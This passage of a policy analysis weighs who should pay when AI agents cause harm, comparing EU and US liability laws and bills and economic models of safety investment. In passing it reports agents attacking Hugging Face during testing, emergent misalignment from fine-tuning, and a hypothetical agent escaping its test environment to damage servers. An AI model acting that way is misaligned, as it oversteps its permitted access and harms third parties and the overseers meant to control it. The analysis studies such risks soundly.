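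The directive has two important gaps. First, it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This might cover a university's open-weight model, but not a product that a company builds with it for sale. Second, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was within its control. A developer might use this defence for a dangerous tendency that no test could have revealed, the kind of harm that Weil wants strict liability to cover. EU countries can remove this defence under some conditions.

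### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act affects who counts as responsible for a model, though it does not compensate anyone. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The earlier provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it generally has to cooperate with the new provider.

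High-risk uses include safety components in water supply, and the Act's recitals give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example. If the valve agent qualifies, the software firm that turned a general-purpose model into a valve controller is the provider. The utility would become the provider if it made the change itself. This divides regulatory duties well, because whoever chooses a dangerous use has to test the system for that use.

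The test is different for general-purpose models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggests treating a fine-tuner as the provider of a modified model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer used 3 million processor-hours, the fine-tuner would have to use more than 1 million. A software firm training on pump logs might use a few hundred. The Commission expected few fine-tuners to reach the threshold, and those that do have duties only for their modification.

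Computing power is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, though it is easy to measure. Betley and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on only a few thousand coding examples. Anyone who did the same would use far too little computing power to become the model's provider under the guideline. The threshold may be a sensible way to decide who must write technical documentation, but a court should not use it to decide who pays for an accident. It is also unclear whether a guideline about models can define a "substantial modification" for the Product Liability Directive, which is about products.

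### Other proposals in Europe

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation that would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. It defined two kinds of operator. The frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its operation. The backend operator continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support, and so also has some control over that risk.

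The utility fits the first description almost as well as it fits the German keeper test. A developer that serves the model through its own interface fits the second, but one that licensed out a copy and provides no ongoing support probably does not. If valve agents had been on the proposal's list of high-risk systems, the plant's owner could have sued the utility, and also the developer if the developer ran the model. The two would have been jointly liable, except where product liability law already covered the backend operator.

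The operators would have divided the bill according to how much control each had over the risk. This improves on the Russian recourse rule, which divides it by fault and is unclear when nobody was at fault. Control is also difficult to measure, but each operator has some. The proposal capped compensation at 1 million euros for damage to property and 2 million for death or injury. That might cover some pumps but would be a trivial share of the losses from a blackout.

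The Parliament cannot introduce most EU laws itself, and the European Commission never took up this plan. In 2022 the Commission instead proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

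*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Parliament's centrist parties split over AI liability in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it to be brought back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kokalari had led the Parliament's work on a package that weakened the Act and delayed a core part of it.

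*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it has asked companies about their safety practices. This oversight may prevent some accidents, but fines go to the public budget, so the plant's owner would still need another law to get compensation.

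Saliba's request wouldn't have helped in the utility's accident either, because the old directive required fault. Van Sparrentak is right that there is a gap. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any sale, and the main victim was a company, so the Product Liability Directive would be a poor fit for a similar attack in Europe. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

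### The AI LEAD Act

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI LEAD Act* (*S. 2937*). Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill would allow claims for careless design, poor warnings and broken warranties. It would also make developers strictly liable for defective products that are unreasonably dangerous, even if they had taken all possible care.

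A deployer would be liable as a developer only if it substantially modified the product or intentionally misused it. If it did neither, the court would have to dismiss it from the lawsuit on request, as long as the developer is also being sued and can pay. The utility used the agent as intended, so it would be dismissed, and the plant's owner would be left to sue the companies that made the agent. Vietnam's law has the opposite result.

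The plant's owner would then have to prove a defect. For a design claim, the owner would generally have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The invented simulation of the dry week would be useful evidence, because in it a rival's model with the same fine-tuning caused far fewer surges. The developer would answer that its own model was nearly harmless before the software firm fine-tuned it.

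That answer may not be enough. The bill would protect a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, unless the developer had authorised the change or could reasonably have anticipated it. A developer that licensed its model for fine-tuning had plainly authorised the change. The software firm could also be a developer, since the bill treats fine-tuning as part of a product's design.

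If the developer is insolvent or beyond the reach of US courts, the deployer owes whatever the developer would have owed. The deployer can then seek recourse, including for its legal costs. A utility that runs a foreign company's open-weight model would therefore have good reason to check whether the developer is solvent and can be sued in the United States. Foreign developers would also have to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits, but this does not guarantee that they have any money in the country.

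The bill covers financial loss as well as physical harm. If the valve agent emptied the plant's bank account instead of wrecking its pumps, the owner would avoid the difficulty of recovering such losses under traditional strict liability. The bill would also apply to new lawsuits over earlier harm, according to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Developers could not use their contracts to waive deployers' rights or unreasonably limit liability.

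One clause is badly drafted. If the developer and the deployer both contributed to the harm, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally means that each party is liable for the whole harm, not just a portion, so courts could read the clause either way. The difference could be large whenever one firm can't pay.

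The bill also requires very little of the utility. Failing to limit the valves' speed is neither a modification nor intentional misuse, so a careless utility could escape liability under the bill. The plant's owner might still be able to sue the utility for negligence under state law, which the bill would override only where the two conflict.

### Proposals from 2026

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. One section of the version from her office has the same headings on developer and deployer liability as the AI LEAD Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm.

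The attack on Hugging Face and other incidents led to more proposals in the autumn. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He told a Senate hearing that if an AI product causes significant harm, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced legislation that would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking.

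Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. Nobody in the utility's accident was reckless, and the agent did not hack anything, so this bill would not help the plant's owner. It better suits a case like California's against OpenAI, where the state alleges deliberate risk-taking.

At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. He also warned that some criminal laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders.

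On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents. The plant's owner is such a third party. Like the AI LEAD Act, the draft focuses on the developer rather than the firm that deploys the agent.

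*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another Senate plan, a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A duty of care would leave the plant's owner with a negligence claim, which would fail if every firm had been careful. If the override reached ordinary injury claims under state law, victims could lose rights they have now.

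The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support holding developers financially responsible and think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But Eastland notes that few precedents settle who pays for harm caused by a rogue agent, partly because both the developer and the user shape what a model does.

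Relying on existing law therefore leaves the courts to decide who the possessor is. That could work reasonably well over time, since judges can treat a tutoring app and a valve controller differently. But the plant's owner would have to pay for the lawsuit that sets the precedent, and until then neither the utility nor the developer would know how much of the risk to insure.

A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't determine which of them is liable. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in some states that would make developers and deployers jointly liable, while others protect companies that follow recognised risk management practices.

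The Future of Life Institute has written two model bills for states. Its strict liability bill would make every frontier developer in the chain jointly liable for catastrophic harm, but exempt deployers, integrators, hosting providers and users. Developers that release open weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use or modified version, but only for five years. A time limit seems as sensible here as for stolen weights, though five years is a long time in AI.

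The bill would divide the cost among developers by how much each contributed to the harm. There may be no single correct division, as the simulated surges showed, but the victim would at least not have to wait for one. The bill would not cover the wrecked pumps, because they would hardly count as a catastrophe. The institute's other model bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026) treats AI as a product and would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable.

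### The wrecked pumps and the fine-tuner

The table shows who would have to pay for the pumps under each proposal or law, assuming again that everyone took reasonable care. It leaves out the AI Act, which has no rules on compensation.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law | In force | Utility |
| Vietnam's November 2025 draft | Dropped | Utility or provider |
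| Russia's March 2026 bill | Liability rules dropped | Probably nobody |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Nobody, because the plant is a business |
| European Parliament's 2020 proposal | Dropped | Utility, and perhaps a developer that runs the model |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Nobody |
| AI LEAD Act | Pending | Developer or software firm, if the product is defective |
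| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Pending | Nobody |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft | Perhaps the developer |
| Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill | Model bill | Nobody, unless the harm is catastrophic |

A careful software firm would be liable under few of these rules, even though its fine-tuning turned a general-purpose model into a valve controller. It would be most exposed to liability under the AI LEAD Act and Vietnam's abandoned draft.

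Under several of the rules, the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuning depends on whether the developer could have foreseen it. The AI LEAD Act works this way, and the EU directive's test for substantial modification and the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill work roughly the same way. The bill treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. These rules protect a developer from liability for bizarre modifications. But developers now know that customers will fine-tune their models and that doing so can weaken safeguards, so this protection may not help them much.

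A developer could try to make fine-tuning "unforeseeable" by banning it in the licence. The ban would be believable if the model ran only on the developer's own servers, where the developer could enforce it, but much less so for an open-weight model.

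## Which allocation rewards safety investment: the economic models

If the valve agent wrecks the plant's pumps, Vietnam's law makes the utility pay, while the AI LEAD Act would hold the firms that built the agent liable. Economists compare such rules by asking how much each firm would spend on safety beforehand if it knew the rule. A developer that could have to pay compensation might train its model more carefully, and a utility in that position might cap how fast its valves close.

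A firm should keep spending on safety as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A firm that must pay for all the harm will do this out of self-interest. A firm that must pay for a third of the harm will stop earlier, once another dollar prevents less than three dollars of harm, because it saves only one of those three dollars. In general, a firm that pays for a share *s* of the harm stops once another dollar prevents less than 1/*s* dollars of it.

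This creates a problem when several firms can reduce the same harm, because their shares of the loss add up to 100% and they can't each bear all of it. If the developer bears the whole loss, the fine-tuner and the utility have no reason to take care. If the three firms split the loss equally, each invests too little in safety. Steven Shavell, a pioneer of the economics of accident law, makes the same point about injurers who share strict liability.

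### Why a cleverer formula doesn't help

The shares could change as the harm grows, or jump at some threshold, rather than being fixed percentages. But Holmstrom (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no such formula can work in the similar case of workers who divide what they produce together. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), go through the proof in detail.

Suppose three workers are putting in exactly the right amount of effort, and one slacks off just enough to lower output by $1. At the right level of effort, this saves the worker about $1 worth of trouble, so the formula must cut that worker's pay by at least $1 to prevent it. Because nobody can see who slacked, the formula must cut everyone's pay by $1, or $3 in total. But the workers divide all the output among themselves, so a $1 drop in output can lower their total pay by only $1.

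Splitting the cost of an accident among the three firms can't make all of them careful enough. Each firm would have to pay a dollar for every extra dollar of harm, but the victim is owed only one dollar in total. Joint and several liability doesn't avoid this, because once the firms have settled up with each other, their shares still add up to one dollar per dollar of harm.

### An example with three firms

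Some shares are still better than others. Suppose the valve agent causes expected harm of $120 million a year if nobody spends anything on safety. If the developer spends *x*, the fine-tuner *y* and the deployer *z*, all in millions of dollars a year, the expected harm falls to

120 − 12√*x* − 6√*y* − 4√*z*

Because of the square roots, each extra dollar helps less than the one before. All the numbers are invented. In this version, the developer's spending matters most.

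A developer that bears a share *s* of the harm will spend 36*s*². Once it has spent *x*, another dollar prevents 6/√*x* dollars of harm, and the developer stops when that equals 1/*s*. By the same reasoning, the fine-tuner will spend 9*s*² and the deployer 4*s*², where *s* is each party's own share. The table gives the results in millions of dollars, rounded.

| Who bears the harm | Developer spends | Fine-tuner spends | Deployer spends | Expected harm | Harm plus spending |
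|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | 0 | 0 | 4 | 112 | 116 |
| Equal thirds | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 87.3 | 92.8 |
| Developer only | 36 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 84 |
| Developer 80%, fine-tuner 20% | 23 | 0.4 | 0 | 58.8 | 82.2 |
| Each firm faces the whole harm | 36 | 9 | 4 | 22 | 71 |

The lowest possible total is 71. Whatever the shares, harm plus spending comes to

71 + 36(1 − *a*)² + 9(1 − *b*)² + 4(1 − *c*)²

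where *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of the developer, the fine-tuner and the deployer. The 36 is what society gains if the developer takes full care, since it then spends 36 to prevent 72 of harm. The corresponding gains from the fine-tuner and the deployer are 9 and 4. Society loses all of a firm's gain if the firm bears nothing, and a quarter of it if the firm bears half.

This formula shows why the best split gives the fine-tuner a share. When the first 1 percent of the harm moves from the developer to the fine-tuner, society loses less than 0.01 because the developer is slightly less careful, but gains about 0.18 because the fine-tuner is more careful. The deployer's care is worth too little here to justify giving the deployer a share.

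The best split is only 1.8 better than making the developer pay for everything, whereas making the deployer pay for everything is 32 worse. In this example, choosing the right main payer matters far more than dividing the costs precisely. That is encouraging, because nobody will ever know the true numbers this well.

### When the deployer matters most

The ranking reverses if the deployer's spending has the 12 in front of its square root and the developer's has the 4. Making only the deployer liable then gives a total of 84, and making only the developer liable gives 116. The best split is 80 percent for the deployer and 20 percent for the fine-tuner.

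The law professor Guido Calabresi called the party that should bear the loss the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. In the example, every firm that takes full care prevents two dollars of harm for each dollar it spends, so none of them prevents harm more cheaply than the others. The developer is the best choice in the original version because it has the most harm to prevent.

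The cheapest cost avoider also depends on the type of accident. The utility is the cheapest cost avoider for the surges, since it could have prevented them all with a simple limit on the valves. The developer probably is when an agent breaks into strangers' computers, because better training would do more to prevent this than a typical customer could.

The example also assumes that each firm's care works independently of the others'. A valve limit that stops every surge would make the developer's extra training useless against surges, though still useful against other accidents. Giving both firms a strong reason to prevent surges would then be wasteful.

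A legislature may not know which version of the example applies. If both are equally likely, making only the developer or only the deployer liable gives an average total of 100, the mean of 84 and 116. Splitting the harm equally between them gives a total of 90 in either version. This is a decent argument for sharing liability while people still know little about which precautions work.

### Charging more than the harm

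The last row of the table gives the ideal total of 71, but it requires each firm to pay for the whole harm. The expected harm is 22, so the three firms pay 66 between them. The victims need only 22, so the other 44 has to go to someone else, such as the government. In Holmstrom's terms, the scheme does not balance the budget. He argues that administering such a scheme is a new role for a principal, someone outside the team.

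Tripling the bill has serious drawbacks. The three firms would spend a total of 115, with 49 going to safety and 66 to payments. If the agent were worth 100 to its users, society would gain from it, because safety spending and harm would total only 71, but the firms would lose money and withdraw it. The government could fix this by giving the firms a yearly grant that did not depend on accidents. The firms would also have a strong shared reason to hide accidents, because each dollar of harm that came to light would cost them three dollars in total. If they planned their safety spending together, they would spend too much for the same reason.

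Border describes a threshold scheme that pays every worker a fixed amount if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short. This gives every worker a reason to do their part, at least when output depends only on effort. Accidents also depend on luck, so a rule that punished all three firms after any bad year would often punish careful firms.

### Negligence for some and residual liability for one

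Holmstrom's result assumes that nobody can observe what each member of the team did. Courts can sometimes observe this, and then a negligence rule works well because it judges each firm by its own care rather than by the total harm.

Suppose the law requires the fine-tuner to spend 9 and the deployer to spend 4, and makes a firm that falls short pay for the entire harm. The developer has residual liability, so it pays whenever both of the others met their standard. The fine-tuner can spend 9 and owe nothing, or spend less and face a total cost of more than 31, so it will spend 9. The deployer will spend 4 for the same reason. The developer expects to pay for all the remaining harm, so it spends 36. Harm plus spending comes to 71, and no two firms pay for the same harm.

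Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, who study the economics of law, have proposed a rule of this kind for robots. Operators and victims bear the cost of accidents caused by their own negligence, and the manufacturer pays for accidents when nobody was negligent. This gives manufacturers a reason to do research that makes robots safer. It should also make unsafe robots more expensive, because their manufacturers have to charge enough to cover the accidents.

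In principle, any of the three firms in the example could bear the residual liability, as long as courts could set and check the right standard for the other two. That is hard for AI. A court can easily find out whether a utility limited its valves, but it would struggle to decide how much a developer should have spent on alignment research in a given year. This favours putting the residual liability on the developer, because it must then judge for itself which research is worthwhile.

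If courts could check only the deployer's care, and the developer bore all the residual liability, the fine-tuner would spend nothing on safety and the total would be 80. Giving the fine-tuner a fifth of the residual liability would lower the total to 78.2.

A careful utility would have little reason to ask whether it needs the agent at all, unless the developer charged riskier customers more. The same is true when all liability is channelled to the developer.

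### Bargaining over safety

So far, the firms have only reacted to the law, but they could also make deals with each other. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain at no cost, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter how the law assigns rights and liabilities.

Suppose the law makes only the deployer liable. Without a deal, harm plus spending comes to 116. But the deployer can offer to pay for the developer's safety work, which costs 36 and prevents 72 of harm, and for the fine-tuner's, which costs 9 and prevents 18. Both payments save the deployer more than they cost, so the firms make the deal and the total falls to 71. The total would also be 71 if the law made the developer liable, because the developer could then pay the other two to be careful. The choice of liable firm therefore affects how money is divided among the three but has no effect on safety.

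This result holds only if the firms can check that the promised safety work was done. If they can't, they can still agree on an indemnity, in which one firm promises to cover another's liability. But an indemnity only changes the shares, which still add up to one. In the original example, firms that could trade only indemnities would settle on 80 percent for the developer and 20 percent for the fine-tuner, for a total of 82.2. That is much better than 116, but the remaining loss of 11.2 comes from care that nobody can verify, and no indemnity can remove it.

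Customers may also be unable to coordinate. Suppose extra safety training would cost a developer $36 million and save each of 100 utilities $1 million. The utilities would save $100 million in total, so together they would be willing to pay for the training. But no single utility will pay $36 million to save $1 million, and each would rather let the others pay. The developer could recover the cost by charging every customer more, if customers can tell that the model is safer and the higher prices capture enough of their savings.

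### When a safety standard backfires

Two recent models involve bargaining along an AI supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines minimum safety standards instead of liability. The developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer still. Safer products earn more, but each safety improvement costs a firm more than the one before.

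The simplest version of their model has equal costs for both firms. If they also split the revenue equally, the formulas give these results.

| Minimum safety level | Developer reaches | Final product reaches | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
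| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no standard, the final product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Setting a standard of 0.38 for the specialist lowers that level to 0.38. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.38 regardless, so it stops doing any safety work itself. The specialist does only the minimum, because further improvements would cost it more than they would earn. With a standard of 0.49, the developer's profit rises by almost a third and the specialist's nearly disappears.

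Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever both firms get part of the revenue. They simulate nearly 50,000 games in which firms choose performance as well as safety, and find the effect there too.

Well-chosen standards for both firms have the opposite effect. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both firms earn more. They could have agreed on this without regulation, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement. This is the sharing problem again, applied to revenue instead of harm. Each firm pays the full cost of its safety work but gets only half the extra revenue, so both do too little until a standard requires more.

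A negligence rule could backfire in a similar way if courts judged only the finished product's safety and only the deployer could be liable, because the developer might then leave the safety work to its customers. The residual liability in the previous example prevents this by making the developer pay for every accident that careful customers could not avoid.

### Why Tsoy's model doesn't backfire

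*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use the same chatbot, which sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money through lost reputation or penalties but cost the developer nothing directly.

The developer first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with the developer over the access fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers. The developer has a reason to invest in safety even though it doesn't pay for accidents, because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

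The developer may still invest too little. Suppose that extra training would cost it $1 million and save ten agencies $200,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the developer is a weak bargainer and captures only 40 percent of the savings through its fees, it gets $800,000 and doesn't do the training. The agencies would collectively pay more, but each bargains separately. Tsoy suggests that subsidies for the developer's safety work, partly funded by taxes on the firms, might help.

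The agencies partly make up for safety training the developer doesn't do. Each does whatever training it needs to reach its target level of safety. If the developer does less, the agencies do more, and the chatbots end up just as safe, as long as the agencies were already doing some training themselves. The main loss is then duplicated work, because ten agencies pay for similar training that the developer could have done once. The chatbots are less safe only if the developer would otherwise have gone beyond the agencies' targets.

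Competition pushes the agencies to invest more than would maximize the industry's profits, because each gains at the others' expense when its costs fall. But more intense competition can shrink profits so much that total safety investment falls.

In this economic model, a minimum safety standard for the agencies' chatbots either changes nothing or increases safety, and it never reduces the developer's own investment. However, a very strict standard could lead the agencies to stop using the developer's AI model.

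Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost model and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the firms fix the developer's share of the revenue before it does any safety work, so a developer that leaves the work to the specialist avoids the cost and keeps the same share. In Tsoy's model, the firms bargain after the developer has invested. If the developer has left more of the training to the agency, the agency has less money left to pay it, and the developer's fee falls.

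Which economic model is more realistic depends on the customer. A national power company that negotiates its own fee after testing an AI resembles the agencies in Tsoy's model. A small water utility that accepts the standard price and can't judge the AI's safety has no way to penalize the developer for skipping safety work, so Laufer and colleagues' warning seems more relevant to it.

### Making the developer liable in Tsoy's model

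In an appendix, Tsoy considers making the developer pay for some of the accidents. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the developer, safety investment and profits stay the same. The developer charges higher fees to cover the new cost, and the agencies can afford them because they pay less for accidents.

This is a modern version of Coase's argument, and it needs similar conditions. In this version of the model, the developer and each agency bargain over the agency's safety training as well as the fee, so they can agree on how careful the agency will be. Firms in the three-firm example could do this only if they could check each other's work. The result is a reason to doubt that naming the developer automatically makes models safer, but it is weak evidence about a utility that accepts standard terms without bargaining.

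Adding new liability is different from moving existing liability between firms. If nobody currently pays for a type of harm, making the developer pay usually increases safety investment, provided that such investment can prevent most of the harm. If it can prevent little of the harm, the extra cost mostly makes the business less profitable, and safety investment can fall. The firms may currently ignore losses to strangers such as the plant's owner, and a strict liability rule covering those losses would add liability, however the firms then shared it.

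Tsoy's model covers frequent, smaller errors that become predictably rarer as a firm collects more training data, and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. Access fees can reflect these smaller errors because firms can estimate and pay for them. Firms can neither estimate nor pay for an accident that blacks out a country, so the finding that it doesn't matter who is liable cannot be extended to such an accident.

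### Firms that cannot pay

A firm with $250 million can't pay more than that in damages, so when it decides how much to spend on preventing a $1 billion accident, it counts only a quarter of the harm. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and Shavell analysed the problem formally in 1986.

In the original three-firm example, suppose only the developer is liable and it can pay only a quarter of the damages. It will spend 2.25 on safety instead of 36, and harm plus spending will rise from 84 to about 104. If a well-funded fine-tuner has to cover the other three-quarters, the total falls to about 96. Joint liability, which protected victims in the earlier example with an insolvent fine-tuner, here also gives a solvent firm a reason to be careful.

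*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines when a manufacturer should pay for harm its customers cause to strangers. For example, a customer's lawnmower might fling a stone into a neighbour's eye, or a customer might commit murder with a gun. Both the manufacturer and the customer can reduce the risk, and manufacturers compete.

If customers can pay for all the harm they cause, making only them liable works perfectly. They use the product carefully and buy it only when its benefits exceed its full cost. They also pay extra for worthwhile safety features, so manufacturers supply them. The sharing problem disappears because customers can see how safe a product is before they buy it.

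In Hay and Spier's model, customers who can't pay in full for the harm they cause are too careless, buy too much and have little interest in safety features. The best strict liability rule makes the customer pay as much as possible and the manufacturer pay the rest. Customers are still somewhat careless, but manufacturers design the product as safely as they should, and the price reflects the harm. Hay and Spier call this "residual-manufacturer liability" because the manufacturer covers the damages the customer can't pay. In the proposal by Guerra, Parisi and Pi, the manufacturer pays for accidents without fault, even if the customer could pay.

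The utility fits the first case only if it can pay and can also judge the model's safety. A large power company might be able to do both, but a small utility may be able to do neither, and then the developer has to cover the shortfall. This is a stronger reason for involving the developer than any difference in fault between the two.

### When careful customers pay for dangerous ones

Hay and Spier also found that their rule can produce bad outcomes when customers differ. Suppose a product costs $10 to make. Out of every 100 people, 99 cause no harm with it and value it at $12.99. The other person causes $300 of harm and values it at $310.01. Each person values the product at more than its full cost, including harm, so everyone should have it.

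Suppose that customers can't pay damages. If only customers are liable, the price is $10, everyone buys, and society gains about $296 for every 100 customers. If manufacturers must cover the harm, they have to charge $13 to break even, which is one cent more than the 99 harmless customers in each 100 will pay. Only the dangerous customer still buys, the price rises to $310, and society gains one cent.

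Making the manufacturer pay works better than making only customers pay if dangerous customers are more sensitive to price than harmless ones, because the higher price then drives away a larger share of the dangerous customers.

Differences in customers' wealth cause another distortion. Customers who can pay damages dislike a price that also covers other people's accidents, because they would in effect pay twice. Manufacturers respond by selling them a separate version that is excessively safe and too expensive for what it does. Customers who can't pay damages have no reason to choose it. If enough customers can't pay, the rule is still better than making only customers liable.

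These problems arise when manufacturers can't tell their customers apart. An AI developer that runs the model itself often can, and it can charge risky customers more or turn them away. Hay and Spier contrast manufacturers, which usually lose control of a product after selling it, with employers, which can supervise and dismiss staff. A developer with its own interface has some of an employer's powers, so the case for making it cover the shortfall is stronger than it is for a gun maker.

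An open-weight developer, by contrast, can't charge dangerous users for the risk, because it can't tell who is using its model and, if the model is free, has no price to raise. Liability could still affect whether it releases the model and how much testing it does first, but one large claim might end the release for harmless users too.

Hay and Spier admit that they don't know how far up the chain liability should go. The bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995 was made with fertiliser and diesel fuel and carried in a rented truck, and it isn't obvious which of the suppliers, if any, should have paid. Their model suggests a partial answer for AI, that a supplier should be liable only if it could have made the accident less likely at a reasonable cost. The developer will often meet that condition, but a company that only rents out computers often won't.

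### Harms too large to compensate

Some AI accidents could cause more damage than any firm in the chain could pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. He gives the example in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. Once a possible accident is large enough to exceed both the developer's assets and its insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care whether it might be larger.

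Joint liability doesn't solve this, because the combined assets of three firms would still leave almost all of the harm unpaid. Weil proposes collecting the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages that reflect the larger risk the developer took. The aim is for firms to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains how he would calculate the damages.

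Suppose that releasing a model creates $50 million of expected harm in accidents that the developer can pay for, and $500 million of expected harm in catastrophes that it can't. Because the catastrophic harm is ten times as large, a victim who wins $2 million in compensation would receive up to $20 million more in punitive damages. Over all such cases, the developer would expect to pay $50 million in compensation and $500 million in punitive damages.

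The amount also depends on how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If an agent escapes its test environment and damages another company's servers, precautions against that accident would also make a much worse escape less likely, so the court would award most of the $20 million. If a chatbot gives someone bad mortgage advice, the connection is weak and the award would be small.

Under the formula, a developer cannot lower its expected punitive damages by preventing only small accidents. If it halves the number of small accidents but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged, the multiplier doubles from ten to twenty and its expected punitive damages stay at $500 million. If it halves the risk of catastrophe, they fall to $250 million.

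But a developer that prevented every small accident would pay no punitive damages, even if the catastrophic risk stayed the same. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agrees that liability could encourage firms to eliminate the warning signs without doing much to reduce the danger. He would deal with this by giving a lot of weight to the connection between the accident and the catastrophe, which helps only if some small accidents still happen.

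Juries would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Expert estimates differ enormously, so two juries could reach awards for the same accident that differ by a factor of a hundred. Research on which small failures predict large ones could narrow the range, and Weil asks technical AI safety researchers to help with it. American courts might still refuse to make such awards. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy constitutional due process, and Weil's formula could easily produce awards above that ratio.

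Punitive damages bring total liability closer to the total harm, but the developer, fine-tuner and deployer would still have to divide it. A firm that bears a third of the liability would still consider only a third of the benefit of taking care when deciding how much to spend on safety. For catastrophic risks, the argument for assigning most of the liability to the developer is fairly strong, because the most dangerous abilities come mainly from the original training, and a deployer such as a water utility can do little about them beyond choosing a different model.

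Weil also discusses the limits of liability in a blog post for LawAI. One firm's progress could push its rivals to move faster and take less care, but he doesn't think it would be feasible or appropriate to make that firm pay for the resulting harm. Some catastrophes may also come without any smaller accident first, so courts would have had no earlier case in which to award punitive damages.

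## Evidence from industries where liability moved

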